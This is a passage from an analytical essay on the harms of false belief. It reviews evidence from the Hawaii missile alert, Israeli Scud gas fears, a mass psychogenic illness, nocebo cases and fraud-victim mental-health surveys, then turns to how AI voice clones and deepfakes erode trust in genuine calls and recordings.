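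Players felt most stressed when they thought a shock was as likely as not. Their pupils also widened and their skin conducted electricity better, two standard signs of bodily arousal. The calculation allowed for the shocks a player had just received, so the effect of uncertainty was separate from the effect of pain. The players' own uncertainty predicted their stress better than the true odds did. A player who was wrong about the odds therefore tended to feel the stress that matched the mistaken belief.

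The experiment makes it unlikely that doubt reliably calms people, which supports counting those who take a hoax seriously without being sure of it. It doesn't show that a half-believed kidnapping is worse than a fully believed one. The shock in the game was always the same small harm, and a player who knew it was coming could brace for it. When a parent's life seems to be at stake, the size of the possible loss probably matters far more than the exact odds.

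The evidence for bodily effects is patchier than the theory suggests. In *Emotional, physiological, biochemical, and behavioral responses to acute stress and uncertainty*, military personnel made shoot-or-don't-shoot decisions while facing either shocks or harmless vibrations. Their hearts beat faster in the shock condition, but their cortisol levels were no different. The faster heartbeat could reflect receiving shocks as well as expecting them, because mistakes brought shocks and people made the most mistakes in this condition. De Berker and colleagues found raised cortisol, but 20 minutes after the players' first real shocks. *Uncertain Drop vs. Socially Evaluated Cold Pressor*, from 2026, found stronger reactions to an uncertain stressor than to a standard stress test that uses cold water and an observer.

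### The missile alert in Hawaii

At 8:07 on the morning of 13 January 2018, an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly sent a real alert during a drill. The alert, sent to phones, televisions and radios, told people to take shelter from a ballistic missile and said "this is not a drill". The agency did not retract it by the same route until 8:45, 38 minutes later. It would be unethical to deceive a million people in this way deliberately to study the effects.

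Nickolas Jones and Roxane Cohen Silver analysed the wording of 1.2 million tweets to estimate anxiety from six weeks before the alert until 18 days after it. The tweets came from 14,830 people who probably lived in Hawaii. According to UC Irvine (2019), where the research took place, anxiety rose by 3.4% every 15 minutes until the all-clear, or about 9% over the whole alert. For some people it stayed high for at least two days, although 35,000 users had passed on corrections from the agency and a member of Congress. Some people did not know whether to believe the corrections. The British Psychological Society notes that anxiety rose most among people whose earlier tweets had seemed the least anxious.

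The six weeks of earlier tweets make this unusually good evidence, because the researchers did not have to rely on people's memories of how they had felt before. But anxious words are only a rough measure of anxiety. Someone who tweets angrily about the governor two days later may use the word "terrified" without feeling anxious, while someone hiding in a bathroom with their children may not tweet at all. The 9% figure could therefore be too high or too low, and because it is an average, it reveals little about the worst-affected people.

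Fear did not make most people behave wildly. University of Georgia's *Don't panic* describes a survey in which most respondents did not take shelter at once. They checked the news and social media and looked at what others were doing, which in appraisal theory is an attempt to improve both judgements. Many who behaved sensibly still reported trauma and anger in the days afterwards.

A few people did suffer physically. Honolulu's ambulance dispatchers took 29 calls in the hour after the alert, up from the usual 8 to 15, according to HuffPost's *Heart Attack, Car Crash*. Their spokeswoman linked four of them to the alert: an 89-year-old man's fall, a minor car collision, a woman with anxiety and a cardiac arrest. The cardiac arrest patient was a 51-year-old man who had phoned his children to say goodbye, begun vomiting and then collapsed at a health centre. He survived, and his partner said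 he had no known heart disease.

The spokeswoman cautioned that other factors might have played a part in each case, and that patients or their families had linked the cases to the alert. Nobody can be sure the man would have been well that morning without it. But a case-by-case list can also miss people. There were at least 14 more calls in that hour than in a normal one, and the list accounts for only four of them.

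The alert may have done some good too. For *Level of Emergency Preparedness Before and After a False Missile Alert* (2019), Qureshi, Glauberman and colleagues surveyed 209 adults on Oahu, Hawaii. Those who had been more anxious during the alert were more likely to make and practise an emergency plan afterwards. The sample was not representative, as 71% were women and the researchers recruited whoever was easy to reach. If the finding holds, the fear left some households better prepared for a tsunami.

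### Gas masks in Israel

In January and February 1991, Iraq fired 39 Scud missiles at Israel. Israelis feared the missiles would carry poison gas. They had gas masks and kits containing atropine, a nerve-gas antidote that can make a healthy person ill. When the sirens sounded, they sat in sealed rooms. Every warhead turned out to contain ordinary explosive.

Lewis, Fetter and Gronlund (1993), in *Casualties and Damage from Scud Attacks in the 1991 Gulf War*, collected casualty figures from Israeli medical studies. The missiles directly killed two people and injured about 230, nearly all of them lightly. Hospitals treated another 815 people the missiles had not directly injured, mostly for acute anxiety or because they had injected themselves with atropine. Seven people suffocated because they used their gas masks wrongly, and doctors attributed five fatal heart attacks to the Scud strikes.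 Five false alarms sent more than half of the 815 to hospital, which is more people than the missiles injured.

Not all of this harm came from false belief, because most of the danger was real. The fear of being blown up was well founded, and even the fear of gas was partly so, since Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s and might have used them again. The false belief was that gas had arrived, or that a missile was coming when none was. A man who injected himself with atropine acted on such a belief. A woman who put on her mask as a precaution may not have, so if she suffocated, her death is hard to blame on a false belief. The patients from the false alarms are the clearest cases of harm from false belief.

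Counting deaths by attributed cause may also have missed most of the people who died. JTA's *Scud attack may have been deadlier than first thought* reports that researchers at Hadassah Medical School counted 147 deaths in Israel on 18 January, the day of the first attack, although no missile had directly hit anyone. The total was 58% higher than on the same day a year earlier, which implies about 54 extra deaths that day, compared with the 12 indirect deaths attributed over the whole war. A single day from the previous year is a weak basis for comparison. The researchers said they could not be sure of the causes, but suggested stress and breathing problems in masks.

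Barach, Rivkind and colleagues (1998), in *Emergency preparedness and response in Israel during the Gulf War*, also found an abrupt rise that day in deaths from suffocation, heart attack and stroke. They thought much of the extra risk might have come from the length of the first alert, which kept people in their masks and sealed rooms for 140 minutes. If so, a good share of the deaths came from what people did to protect themselves rather than from fear alone. A death certificate listing heart failure as the cause would not show which of the two was responsible, or that there had been an alert.

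The surge did not last. The first day accounted for 64% of the anxiety and atropine cases that hospitals treated, and the second attack for another 15%. People had learned that the missiles carried no gas, and probably also how to use their kits. A false belief may also have eased their fear. Many Israelis believed that American Patriot missiles were shooting down nearly all the Scuds, but the Patriots were far less effective. Lewis and colleagues think this belief was crucial in keeping Israel out of the war.

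### Illness without a poison

On 12 November 1998, a teacher at a high school in McMinnville, Tennessee, noticed a smell like gasoline in her classroom. She soon had a headache, nausea, dizziness and shortness of breath. Several of her students fell ill too. The school sounded the fire alarm, and students watched as ambulances took the teacher and some of their classmates away. A hundred people went to the local emergency room that day, and the hospital kept 38 of them overnight. The school reopened the following Monday, but on Tuesday another 71 people went to the hospital.

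*Mass Psychogenic Illness Attributed to Toxic Exposure at a High School* (Jones, Craig and colleagues, 2000) reports that investigators found no toxin that could explain the illness. They took more than 220 air samples, drilled into the ground around the school, explored nearby caves, surveyed the area from the air, and tested blood and urine from about a hundred people. Nearly a quarter of the initial group of 186 patients said they had a fever, but medical records showed only one with a temperature above 37.7°C.

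A month later, the investigators gave a questionnaire to 284 students, 71 of whom had been ill. Students who knew that a classmate was ill were 3.4 times as likely to have been ill themselves as students who didn't. Those who had seen someone ill were 2.4 times as likely to have been ill as those who hadn't, and girls were 2.4 times as likely as boys. Where students had been in the building made no difference, and the first patients came from 36 classrooms on several separate ventilation systems. The symptoms followed what people had seen and heard rather than the path of the air, which a gas would have followed.

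Students who had been ill had more reason to remember a smell or a sick friend, which would exaggerate the link found by the questionnaire. The diagnosis also rests on a failure to find a poison, and no search can rule out every substance. But it would be unusual for a chemical to make people ill in dozens of rooms and leave no trace in any test. There may well have been a smell, since several floor drains in the first teacher's room had dried out and could let gas up. In that case, people did smell something but were mistaken about its effect on them.

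The belief did harm even though nobody had lied. Jones and colleagues put the medical charges at more than $93,000 and the lost schooling and work at 18,000 person-days. Twelve government agencies, eight laboratories and seven consulting firms spent over 3,000 hours on the case.

A clearer sign that belief can affect the body comes from a single patient. *Nocebo effects with antidepressant clinical drug trial placebos* (Reeves, Ladner and colleagues, 2007) describes a 26-year-old man in an antidepressant trial who swallowed 29 of his capsules and believed he had overdosed. The American Council on Science and Health's *The Man Who Overdosed on Placebo* gives his blood pressure on arrival at hospital as 80/40, which is dangerously low, and his pulse as 110. Doctors had to keep his blood pressure up with intravenous fluids until they learned that the capsules contained no drug. His symptoms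 quickly disappeared when he found out.

This case comes close to carrying out the removal test on a living person. The capsules were already in the man's stomach and stayed there, so what changed was his belief about them. The case shows that belief in an absent danger can cause measurable harm, serious enough to need treatment, but not how often this happens, because doctors write up such cases for being unusual. The man was also in great distress for reasons unrelated to the capsules, which may have contributed to his symptoms.

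Doctors call this a nocebo effect, in which people feel ill because they expect to. *Nocebo effects and participant information leaflets* cites an overview of 1,271 trials in which half of the participants who received placebos reported adverse effects and 5% dropped out because of them. Belief can't have caused all of these complaints, since many people get headaches anyway. *Not so great expectations* therefore compares people who receive no treatment with people who use a salt-water nasal spray and hear that it may cause headaches, nausea or a racing heart. The difference between the groups shows the effect of the expectation.

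Such expectations can come from watching other people as well as from warnings, according to *The Nocebo Effect*, a review of the research. This fits the way the illness spread in Tennessee.

### How long it lasts

One could argue that false-belief harm deserves little attention because most of it is over in hours. There is good evidence for this view. In Tennessee, most symptoms went away quickly once people had oxygen or left the building, and everyone the hospital kept overnight went home the next morning. Israelis were highly distressed during the missile attacks, but *Israeli psychological casualties of the Persian Gulf War* (1991) found that they generally went on functioning, even if they had been injured or lost their homes. Granot (1994), in *Psychiatric Admissions and the Gulf War*, examined official records of Israeli psychiatric facilities from 1990 to 1992 and found no statistical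 evidence that the war had caused extensive long-term stress.

Several weeks of real missiles did not fill psychiatric wards, so a morning's hoax is very unlikely to. But admissions are a coarse measure. Someone who sleeps badly for three months and avoids crowds will seldom be admitted to a psychiatric hospital, and so would rarely appear in Granot's figures. Jones and Silver suggest that false alarms might lead to post-traumatic stress disorder, but they drew this from other research. Their own data stopped after 18 days and contained no diagnoses.

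A short fright can also have lasting effects when it causes a heart attack or an accident. When it causes only distress, most people probably recover within hours or days and a minority take longer. It is hard to predict who will be in that minority. Somer, Keinan and Carmil, in *Psychological adaptation of anxiety disorder patients following repeated exposure to emergency situations*, interviewed 31 patients with anxiety disorders within hours of the first missile attack on Israel and found them no more anxious than 31 other people. The patients tended to use calming techniques, which they may have learned in treatment. In Hawaii, anxiety rose most in people who had previously seemed calm, though part of that may be a statistical effect, since people who happen to score low at one time tend to score closer to average later. Both studies are still evidence against the assumption that hoaxes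 upset only people who were already fragile.

The circumstances of a false alarm may predict its harm better than the personalities of the people it reaches. The 140-minute alert in Israel and the steady rise in anxiety in Hawaii both suggest that an alarm's length affects how much harm it does while it lasts. It is less certain that a longer alarm also slows recovery, because neither study compared long alarms with short ones.

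Control also affects stress. De Berker and colleagues cite classic experiments in which rats showed a weaker stress response to shocks when they could predict or control the timing. People in Hawaii had little control, and one state senator complained that nobody had known what to do in the 12 minutes before a missile would land. Under Lazarus and Folkman's theory, danger to a child should increase a parent's stress, because it raises the stakes and gives the parent a second person to protect, but the studies of Hawaii and Israel do not establish this.

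Whether people believe the correction may matter as much as whether they believed the alarm. More than a month after the Tennessee outbreak, when the school had been open for weeks and the test results were public, local media were still reporting on people who blamed their headaches on a poison, and rumours of a cover-up continued. Jones and colleagues note that a vigorous investigation can strengthen such suspicions, because people take it as a sign that something must be wrong. In *Responding to Mass Psychogenic Illness*, the psychiatrist Simon Wessely wrote that firmly telling the public that the symptoms were probably psychological would help to stop them spreading, but might alienate the people who were already ill.

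It also helps if people can check that they are safe. In 2018 a nerve agent poisoned several people in the English city of Salisbury, though the danger reached very few residents. *Public responses to the Salisbury Novichok incident* reports a survey of 500 local people, of whom 41% were anxious and 7% highly anxious, though only 26 people thought their own health was at risk. Those who could not rule out that they had been exposed were more likely to be anxious, angry and uncertain. People were surveyed only once, so anxiety may also have made it harder for them to rule out exposure.

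None of these episodes involved AI, and most involved an official warning or a real emergency that thousands of people experienced together. A fake kidnapping call reaches one person, who has nobody nearby to check with and believes that a relative is about to die. It should be more frightening than the Hawaii alert while it lasts, but it can end with unusually good proof that the danger was false, when the daughter hears her mother's real voice. People in Santa Ana were far less frightened, if at all, but a search that found no snake could not prove that there was none. Anyone who believed the man's photograph therefore could not be sure that the snake was not in their own garden until he confessed the next day.

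## What fraud research finds beyond the money lost

Most people frightened by a false alarm calm down once they learn the truth, but fraud victims often feel worse, because they discover that someone lied to them on purpose and that they acted on the lie. Fraud is also common enough to study with ordinary health surveys, which is why much of the evidence on how people feel months or years after a deception comes from fraud research.

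Fraud usually involves both deception and financial loss, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes to the harm. Many of the victims in this research lost money, which is distressing even when nobody has lied. If the loss explains most of their distress, we can learn little from fraud research about hoaxes that cost their targets nothing. But if the deception explains much of it, a fake kidnapping call could do lasting damage even when nobody pays the ransom.

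### From sums of money to symptoms

*Financial Fraud, Mental Health, and Quality of Life* (Sarriá, Recio and colleagues, 2019) traces the first detailed account of victims' health to the psychiatrist Linda Ganzini and colleagues in 1990. Ganzini's team studied elderly people in Oregon who had lost savings in a pyramid scheme and found them in substantially worse health than a comparison group of similar age and sex. Later researchers studied pensioners hit by the Maxwell scandal in Britain and investors cheated by Bernard Madoff. These frauds were famous, and their victims may not be typical. More recent studies have surveyed large samples of the public about fraud, so researchers can compare small frauds with ruinous ones.

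Many researchers use standard health questionnaires that do not mention fraud at all. The CES-D-10, a depression scale, has ten items that people score from 0 to 3 according to how often they have felt that way, for a total between 0 and 30. The GHQ-12 covers six symptoms of distress and six signs of good mental health over the past four weeks. In Spain, researchers treat a score above two as a sign of a likely mental disorder that needs care. The COOP/WONCA charts cover nine aspects of health and daily life, such as pain, mood and social activity, and give a total between 9 and 45, with higher scores meaning a worse quality of life. Researchers then compare the scores of victims and non-victims. (Surveys of life satisfaction work in a similar way, and the consumer group Which? has used one to put a money value on victims' lost wellbeing.)

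Other researchers ask victims directly, in surveys or long interviews, what the fraud did to them. Interviews can reveal reactions that no questionnaire lists. But with either method, victims have to judge for themselves which of their troubles the fraud caused. The Police Foundation's *Victims of fraud in England suffer significant health challenges* describes a survey of hundreds of victims in two police areas, in which 92% reported at least one health symptom as a result of the fraud and 58% reported a physical one. One respondent believed that the stress had led to cancer, which a questionnaire can't test.

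A different survey found much milder effects. The EU's fundamental rights agency, FRA (2026), reported on interviews with 26,453 people across the EU. Of these, 24% said that someone had tricked them by message or email into sending money, paying for something or giving away personal data. At most 6% of these victims reported mental health consequences such as depression, and 18% said the fraud had not affected them in any way.

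Part of the gap between 92% and 6% comes from the wording. A bad night's sleep might count as a symptom, but few people would call it a mental health consequence when the example given is depression. The samples also differ. The Police Foundation apparently reached its respondents through police forces, and people who go to the police are likely to be those the fraud hurt most.

### The review and the surveys behind it

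Bai, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Mental health and psychosocial sequelae of fraud victimization*, searched four databases for studies of adults' mental health after fraud. Of the 5,467 records they found, 21 studies met their criteria. Because the studies' designs and scales differed so much, the reviewers summarised the results in words instead of pooling them into one estimate. They found that victims in many countries were more anxious, depressed or ashamed, but could not say by how much.

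Bai and colleagues' central claim is that distress is more closely related to manipulation, betrayal and broken trust than to the amount of money lost. If this were right, it would be strong evidence that deception is harmful in itself. They cite two Spanish studies to show that the size of the loss matters little, but the results of one, the survey by Sarriá and colleagues, suggest the opposite.

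In 2017, interviewers telephoned 4,425 residents of Madrid and asked about their health, then whether a bank fraud had affected them since 2006. About 11% said yes. Many of these people had taken out mortgages with abusive terms or bought preferred shares, a risky investment not designed for small savers. Those who reported one of the main types of fraud rated its effect on their family's finances.

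| Effect on family finances | People | Likely mental disorder | Average quality-of-life score (higher is worse) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fraud | 3,940 | 20.4% | 20.3 |
| Fraud, no or light effect | 150 | 20.6% | 20.4 |
| Fraud, moderate effect | 73 | 28.8% | 22.4 |
| Fraud, severe or very severe effect | 81 | 31.2% | 23.2 |

Sarriá and colleagues found no clear difference in rates of probable disorder between fraud victims whose finances hardly suffered and people who reported no fraud. Victims with severe losses were 1.62 times as likely as people who reported no fraud to have a probable disorder (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 2.25), after adjustment for age, sex, social class and immigrant status. For victims with little or no loss, the adjusted ratio was 1.06 (0.75 to 1.49), so a modest effect is still possible.

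Bai and colleagues say this survey found poorer mental health "independent of financial loss", which is close to the opposite of its result. The survey also had no questions about betrayal, so it can't show that betrayal matters more than money. Sarriá and colleagues describe the other Spanish study, which covered 188 people, as a comparison between victims and the general population. That comparison by itself would not separate small losses from large ones.

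But the Madrid figures don't prove that money is what matters. Victims rated the financial effect themselves, and a depressed person may rate the same loss as more severe. A larger loss may also come with a worse betrayal. A family that lost its savings on the advice of staff at its own bank branch has more reason to feel betrayed than one that paid an improper fee.

The review also wrongly cites Kemp and Erades Pérez (2023), *Consumer Fraud against Older Adults in Digital Society*, as evidence that older victims' mental wellbeing declined. They analysed 26,735 adults of all ages, using the European Commission's *Survey on Scams and fraud experienced by consumers* (2020). They compared victims' reactions with those of other victims, not with the wellbeing of people who had experienced no fraud, so they could not have detected a decline. The review also swaps the reference numbers for two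 papers by Ganzini's team, so a reader looking for the comparison with violent crime will find a paper on catastrophic financial loss. These errors don't mean that fraud is harmless, but the review is more useful as a guide to the literature than as evidence about causes.

According to Bai and colleagues, Ganzini's team found that fraud victims suffered psychological harm comparable to that of victims of violence. This is a good reason not to dismiss fraud as an inconvenience. But the study had only 77 participants, so it could have missed a fairly large difference, and it doesn't show which part of the fraud caused the harm.

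The best evidence for the claim about betrayal comes from romance scams. Monica Whitty and Tom Buchanan studied the accounts of 20 people who had met scammers through online dating, and Bai and colleagues report that the non-financial effects often exceeded the financial ones. These victims had lost a partner as well as money, although the partner had never existed. Sarriá and colleagues cite a separate analysis of several types of internet fraud, which found the greatest emotional impact where the scammer had built a relationship with the victim. Betrayal therefore seems likely to matter a great deal after months of false intimacy, but these findings are weak evidence about the effects of a fake invoice or a hoax picture from a stranger.

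The most serious outcome is suicide. Bai and colleagues include a South Korean analysis, with samples of between 22,483 and 36,008, that linked fraud to a higher risk of suicide among older people, but they do not say how large the increase was. *Associations Between Financial Fraud Victimization and Depressive Symptoms, Loneliness, and Suicidality* (Lin, Hung and colleagues, 2026), a survey of young adults in Taiwan, found that 6.1% of victims and 2.2% of other people had suicidal thoughts, plans or attempts in the past month. After adjustment, the odds were about twice as high among victims, though the estimate rests on 71 people in all and could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 3.6 times.

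### Distress before the fraud

Most of the larger surveys questioned each person only once. These cross-sectional surveys can show that victims are more distressed than other people, but not that fraud caused the distress, because distressed people may be easier to defraud.

For the Taiwanese survey, Lin and colleagues recruited 1,764 people aged 18 to 25 through advertisements on a social media site. The 839 fraud victims averaged 9.8 on the CES-D-10, a depression scale, and the others averaged 7.4. But the victims also reported more trouble with memory and impulse control. After the researchers accounted for these problems, along with age, sex and education, the gap shrank from 2.4 points to about one.

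Forgetful and impulsive people may be both easier to defraud and more prone to depression, in which case much of the original gap has nothing to do with fraud. Or distress after a fraud may make it harder to concentrate, in which case the adjustment has removed part of the real harm. Lin and colleagues think cause and effect may run both ways. A lonely person, for example, has fewer friends to ask about a suspicious message. *Extended editorial*, on fraud in ageing societies, makes a similar point about older people, whose declining mental and physical health may put them at greater risk of fraud.

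In the Madrid survey, all the frauds had happened at least four months before the interview, while the health questions covered at most the past four weeks. The survey therefore measured distress after the fraud, but some victims could already have been anxious or depressed for years before it.

Researchers can solve much of this problem by questioning the same people before and after a fraud, as a Chinese panel study has done for trust in other people. That would help show whether fraud causes distress, but not whether the distress comes from the lie or the loss, since most victims discover both at the same time.

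### Separating the lie from the loss

To separate the harm of being deceived from the harm of losing money, researchers need people who experienced one without the other. Victims who got their money back come close. Britain's Office for National Statistics estimates that about 3 million fraud incidents in England and Wales caused a loss in the year to March 2025, and that victims recovered everything in 2.1 million of them.

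In the Madrid survey, 28.4% of the victims who had received full compensation had a likely mental disorder, against 26.9% of those who had received nothing. These similar rates are weak evidence that the deception did the damage rather than the lost money, because only 63 people had received full compensation. The margin of error for that group is about 11 percentage points, so its true rate could have been as low as the 20% found among people who had not experienced fraud. These victims had also lived with the loss while they made a claim, sometimes through the courts, and that could have harmed them even though they got the money back.

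*The Mental Health Impacts of Internet Scams* (Balcombe, 2025) describes 25 Australians, including Balcombe, whom a fake investment firm deceived. Some cancelled their payments or recovered them through their banks. Those satisfied with their bank's efforts were anxious and depressed for one or two months, while people with heavy losses suffered for much longer. Post-traumatic stress was still common after one to two years, whether or not the loss was significant.

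Balcombe's account suggests that money affects how long depression lasts, while the deception causes distress that remains after a refund. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Balcombe relied on a questionnaire and three interviews with victims whom a police detective had put in touch with one another. Some were dissatisfied with how the banks had handled their complaints, and they may have been angrier than victims who took a refund and moved on.

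People who believed a lie but never paid would make a better comparison, because they had no loss to recover from. The European Commission's survey appears to contain thousands of them. Kemp and Erades Pérez found that 75.7% of the people who had experienced a scam or fraud in the previous two years lost nothing. Those who did lose money had about four times the odds of feeling stressed and more than five times the odds of feeling embarrassed. Since 30% of the whole group felt stressed, the difference in odds of stress implies that very roughly 54% of those who lost money felt stressed, compared with 23% of those who didn't. Because about three times as many people lost nothing as lost money, these estimates imply that more than half of the stressed people had lost nothing.

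However, the survey counted anyone who had received a fake lottery notice or a call from a bogus bank, and many of them probably deleted the message or hung up. People who paid had nearly always believed the lie, but those who paid nothing may have seen through it at once. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of losing money with the effect of believing the lie. The result for embarrassment fits this explanation, since people who were never fooled have little to be embarrassed about. The true effect of losing money could be much smaller than these odds suggest, and distress among people who believed the lie but kept their money could be well above 23%.

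Lin and colleagues came even closer to the right comparison. They asked about 11 types of fraud, including fake kidnappings and "It's me" calls, but classed people as victims only if they had lost money. Someone who spent an hour believing that a relative had been kidnapped, and learned the truth just before paying, went into the comparison group with people who had never received such a call. If these calls do lasting harm, including those people in the comparison group made fraud look less damaging than it is.

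A survey could fix this by asking everyone who lost nothing whether they had believed the approach, and for how long. Among people who received the same kind of call and kept their money, researchers could then compare those who believed it with those who didn't. The comparison would still be imperfect, because anxious people may believe such calls more readily. FRA comes closer than most to asking the right question, because it asks whether people were actually tricked and includes those who gave away personal data without paying. But its published figures combine these people with those who lost money.

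The research gives good reason to think that deception can distress people who lose nothing, but does not yet provide a reliable estimate of how much. *Calls for government action on emotional toll of online scams*, an article on the site YourMoney, reports that 57% of the victims in the Commission's survey suffered only emotional or physical harm. That figure needs careful reading because the most common reaction in the survey was irritation, which someone might also feel at a scam that never fooled them.

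### Shame and the reports that victims don't make

Official figures on shame are lower than interviews with victims might suggest. In the English and Welsh survey, victims reported an emotional effect in 71% of frauds, most often annoyance, and shame, embarrassment or self-blame in 13%. But more than half of the incidents were bank and credit account frauds, and in 90% of those the victim had no contact with the offender. Someone who finds a strange payment on a card statement has usually not been deceived. Shame is probably more common among people whom a fraudster persuaded to pay.

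The Police Foundation's *Behind the screen* describes interviews with victims of online fraud, many of whom felt ashamed and isolated and blamed themselves. Those who had considered themselves good with technology were especially likely to feel this way. Blair Gibbs, the foundation's director, has said that fraud victims, unlike victims of other thefts, often feel gullible and partly responsible, which makes them reluctant to tell others or ask for help. Shame is therefore a harm in itself, and it also keeps other harms hidden.

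Most victims do not go to the authorities. FRA found that 15% had told the police and 56% had told no organisation, including their bank. In England and Wales, the public reporting service Action Fraud recorded 299,046 offences in a year, about 7% of the 4.2 million incidents the survey estimated for the same period. Some of the other victims will have told their banks.

Shame only partly explains why people don't report fraud. According to the European Commission, their decisions depended on whether they had suffered any harm, thought a report would achieve anything, and knew where to send it. Many who didn't report it told their family or friends, which suggests that they were not too ashamed to talk about it.

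People are much more likely to report a fraud when they have lost more money. The Commission found that 21% of people who had experienced a scam or fraud reported it, compared with 44% of those who had lost more than €50. Since only about one in eight had lost that much, the rate among everyone else must have been roughly 18%. A file of complaints will therefore contain far too many expensive frauds relative to cheap ones, and pure cases will be among the rarest, because someone who paid nothing has no refund to ask for.

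Hoaxes that imitate an emergency are a partial exception, because people who believe them call the police immediately. The woman in Lawrence, Kansas, dialled 911 while she still thought her mother was in danger. If she had reached her mother first, she would have had much less reason to call anyone.

A count of AI harms built from complaints or news reports will have the same problem, and simply scaling it up won't solve it. Most victims don't complain, so the number of cases will be too low. But the people who complain have usually suffered more than those who don't, so the average harm per case will be too high. Applying the Police Foundation's 92% to all 4.2 million incidents would give almost 3.9 million frauds that made somebody ill, when most of them were minor thefts that victims found annoying. The foundation multiplied only by the number of crimes on police records to estimate that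 56,000 victims a year want treatment or support, and it warned that its sample might not be representative even of those crimes.

Comparisons between places are unreliable too. In FRA's survey, 65% of victims in Hungary had contacted some organisation, against 22% in Romania. If the two countries had equal numbers of victims, a count of complaints would make the problem look about three times as large in Hungary. News coverage also favours unusual stories, which at present gives more attention to AI. A database built from news could therefore miss most of the distress that scams cause and still exaggerate AI's share of it.

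### Scams that use AI

Most of the frauds in this research involved no AI or took place before voice cloning was cheap. Balcombe lists voice cloning and deepfakes among scammers' methods but did not measure their effects. Many victims would not know whether AI had played a part, even if a survey asked.

Much of what researchers have learned about victims' reactions should still apply when scammers use AI. A man who thinks he is talking to his daughter doesn't know that software made her voice, so he can't react to that. When he finds out, he has the same reasons as any other victim to worry about the money, feel foolish and keep quiet. Impersonating a relative was already common without AI. A quarter of the victims in FRA's survey had encountered someone who posed as a family member or claimed to be asking for help on a relative's behalf.

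These rates should not be applied to the Santa Ana photograph, a fake picture of a snake. The Madrid survey measured the effects of mortgages and investments that could burden a family for years, and Whitty and Buchanan's participants had been attached to someone who did not exist. Believing the photograph involved neither debt nor a broken relationship, so it would be wrong to assume that a third of the people who believed it developed a mental disorder, or that a third of those who did would have been well had they not believed it.

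Victims of AI deception may also differ from the fraud victims in these surveys. If a cloned voice can fool almost anyone, its victims will include more people who were healthy, cautious and well informed beforehand. Earlier depression or poor memory would then explain less of their distress than in the Taiwanese survey.

Shame is harder to predict. Some victims may find it easier to forgive themselves for trusting a perfect copy of their mother's voice than for believing a badly spelled email. Others, like the people in *Behind the screen* who were proud of their technical skill, may feel more foolish because they had read about cloned voices and thought they would recognise one.

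## How deception lowers trust among people who were not deceived

A cloned voice can harm someone who never hears it. Suppose a man gets a call in a copy of his daughter's voice, realizes it is fake and hangs up without losing anything. A month later his daughter calls because she really is in trouble. He hesitates because of the earlier call, and she waits longer for help.

### Why fake calls discredit real ones

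Suppose a relative makes a real distress call once a year, and someone fakes one once a century. Over a century, the family receives 100 real calls and one fake, so if the fake sounds just like the real thing, the chance that any particular call is real is 100/101, or about 99%. If fakes also come once a year, only half the calls are real, and the family has much less reason to believe the relative, even though she is as honest as ever and sounds the same. In general, when real calls arrive at a rate *r* and fakes at a rate *f*, the chance that a call is real is *r* / (*r* + *f*).

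Even so, the family shouldn't ignore a call. If ignoring a real call would be 100 times as bad as responding to a fake, responding is better whenever the chance that the call is real exceeds 1/101, or about 1%. But it makes sense to check first, perhaps by asking a question only the relative could answer. Suppose real callers pass this check 95% of the time and fake callers 5% of the time. If the two kinds of call are equally common, 95% of the calls that pass are real, which restores most of the lost confidence. However, every real caller has to wait for the check, and one in twenty fails it. Those who fail may be the ones who most need help, because they are hurt or too frightened to think.

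Emergency dispatchers, who now also get hoax calls in AI voices, face the same problem with larger numbers. The same number of hoaxes discredits reports of rare emergencies more than reports of common ones. If an area had 10,000 genuine reports of chest pain a year, a hundred hoaxes would still leave 99% of the reports true, but if it had one real gunman in a school each year, a hundred hoaxes would leave only about 1% of those reports true.

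Police still respond to such reports, and rightly, since ignoring a real gunman would be far more than 100 times as bad as searching an empty corridor. Police who doubt a report are therefore more likely to ask extra questions, send fewer cars or drive more slowly than to send no one. The woman in Newark predicted this kind of delay after the monkey hoax. Hoaxes also delay help for real callers by tying up officers, which would happen even if dispatchers believed everyone.

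This damage can count as false-belief harm either directly or indirectly. If a father wrongly decides that his daughter's real call is fake, whatever she suffers as a result counts directly. If he instead spends two minutes checking, he believes nothing false, but the delay counts indirectly because he would have no reason to check if fake calls never fooled anyone.

The calculation also assumes that people know how common fakes are, and few do. Someone who has read a lot about voice cloning may act as if he gets a fake call every year, when the true rate is one a century. He will then treat a call as equally likely to be real or fake, although 99% of such calls are real. Trust can therefore fall because fakes have become more common or because people think they have.

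### Uncertainty and the liar's dividend

In 2020, Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick published an early experiment on deepfakes and trust. They showed 2,005 British adults one of three versions of a video in which a synthetic Barack Obama crudely insults Donald Trump. The full video revealed that it was fake, but the two shorter clips, of 4 and 26 seconds, did not. They then asked whether Obama had ever used the insult. About 15% of those who saw the 4-second clip said yes, as did 16% of those who saw the 26-second clip and 17% of those who saw the full video. The clips left more people unsure, with 35% and 37% answering "I don't know", compared with 27.5% after the full video.

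People who were unsure also trusted news on social media less. The clips raised the share of unsure people by 8.5 percentage points, and unsure people scored 0.175 points lower on a trust question with four possible answers. Multiplying the two gives a tiny average fall in trust through uncertainty, about 0.015 points. Vaccari and Chadwick assigned the videos at random but not the uncertainty, so something else could explain part of its link with trust. The experiment is therefore better evidence that deepfakes cause confusion than that they lower trust.

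Other research has found little sign that deepfakes are unusually deceptive. WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* describes experiments with 5,724 people in autumn 2020. Deepfake videos damaged a politician's image about as much as other fake news or ordinary attack advertisements did.

The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage a guilty person gains by calling real evidence fake. Their theory, according to a Brennan Center essay, is that as people learn how realistic deepfakes have become, a false claim that a real recording is AI-generated becomes more persuasive.

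*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five experiments with 15,287 American adults between 2021 and 2022. Participants read about or watched a real incident in which one of four former politicians had said something offensive or embarrassing. In four of the experiments, some participants then saw a false claim from the politician that the story was misinformation, while others saw no response. One version of the claim stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and another blamed political opponents.

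For written stories, the two versions of the false claim raised support for the politician by an average of 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations. In the first experiment, 44% of people who saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who saw a false claim. Supporters of the opposing party also became less opposed to the politician.

The dividend mostly disappeared when participants watched a video. In three of four tests, calling the video a deepfake did not clearly help the politician. The exception was the claim that blamed opponents, which raised support by 0.14 standard deviations in November 2022, just after the midterm elections. Schiff and colleagues suggest that people may have felt more partisan then, or that deepfakes had become more familiar. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes had fallen from 22% to 8% since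 the first experiment.

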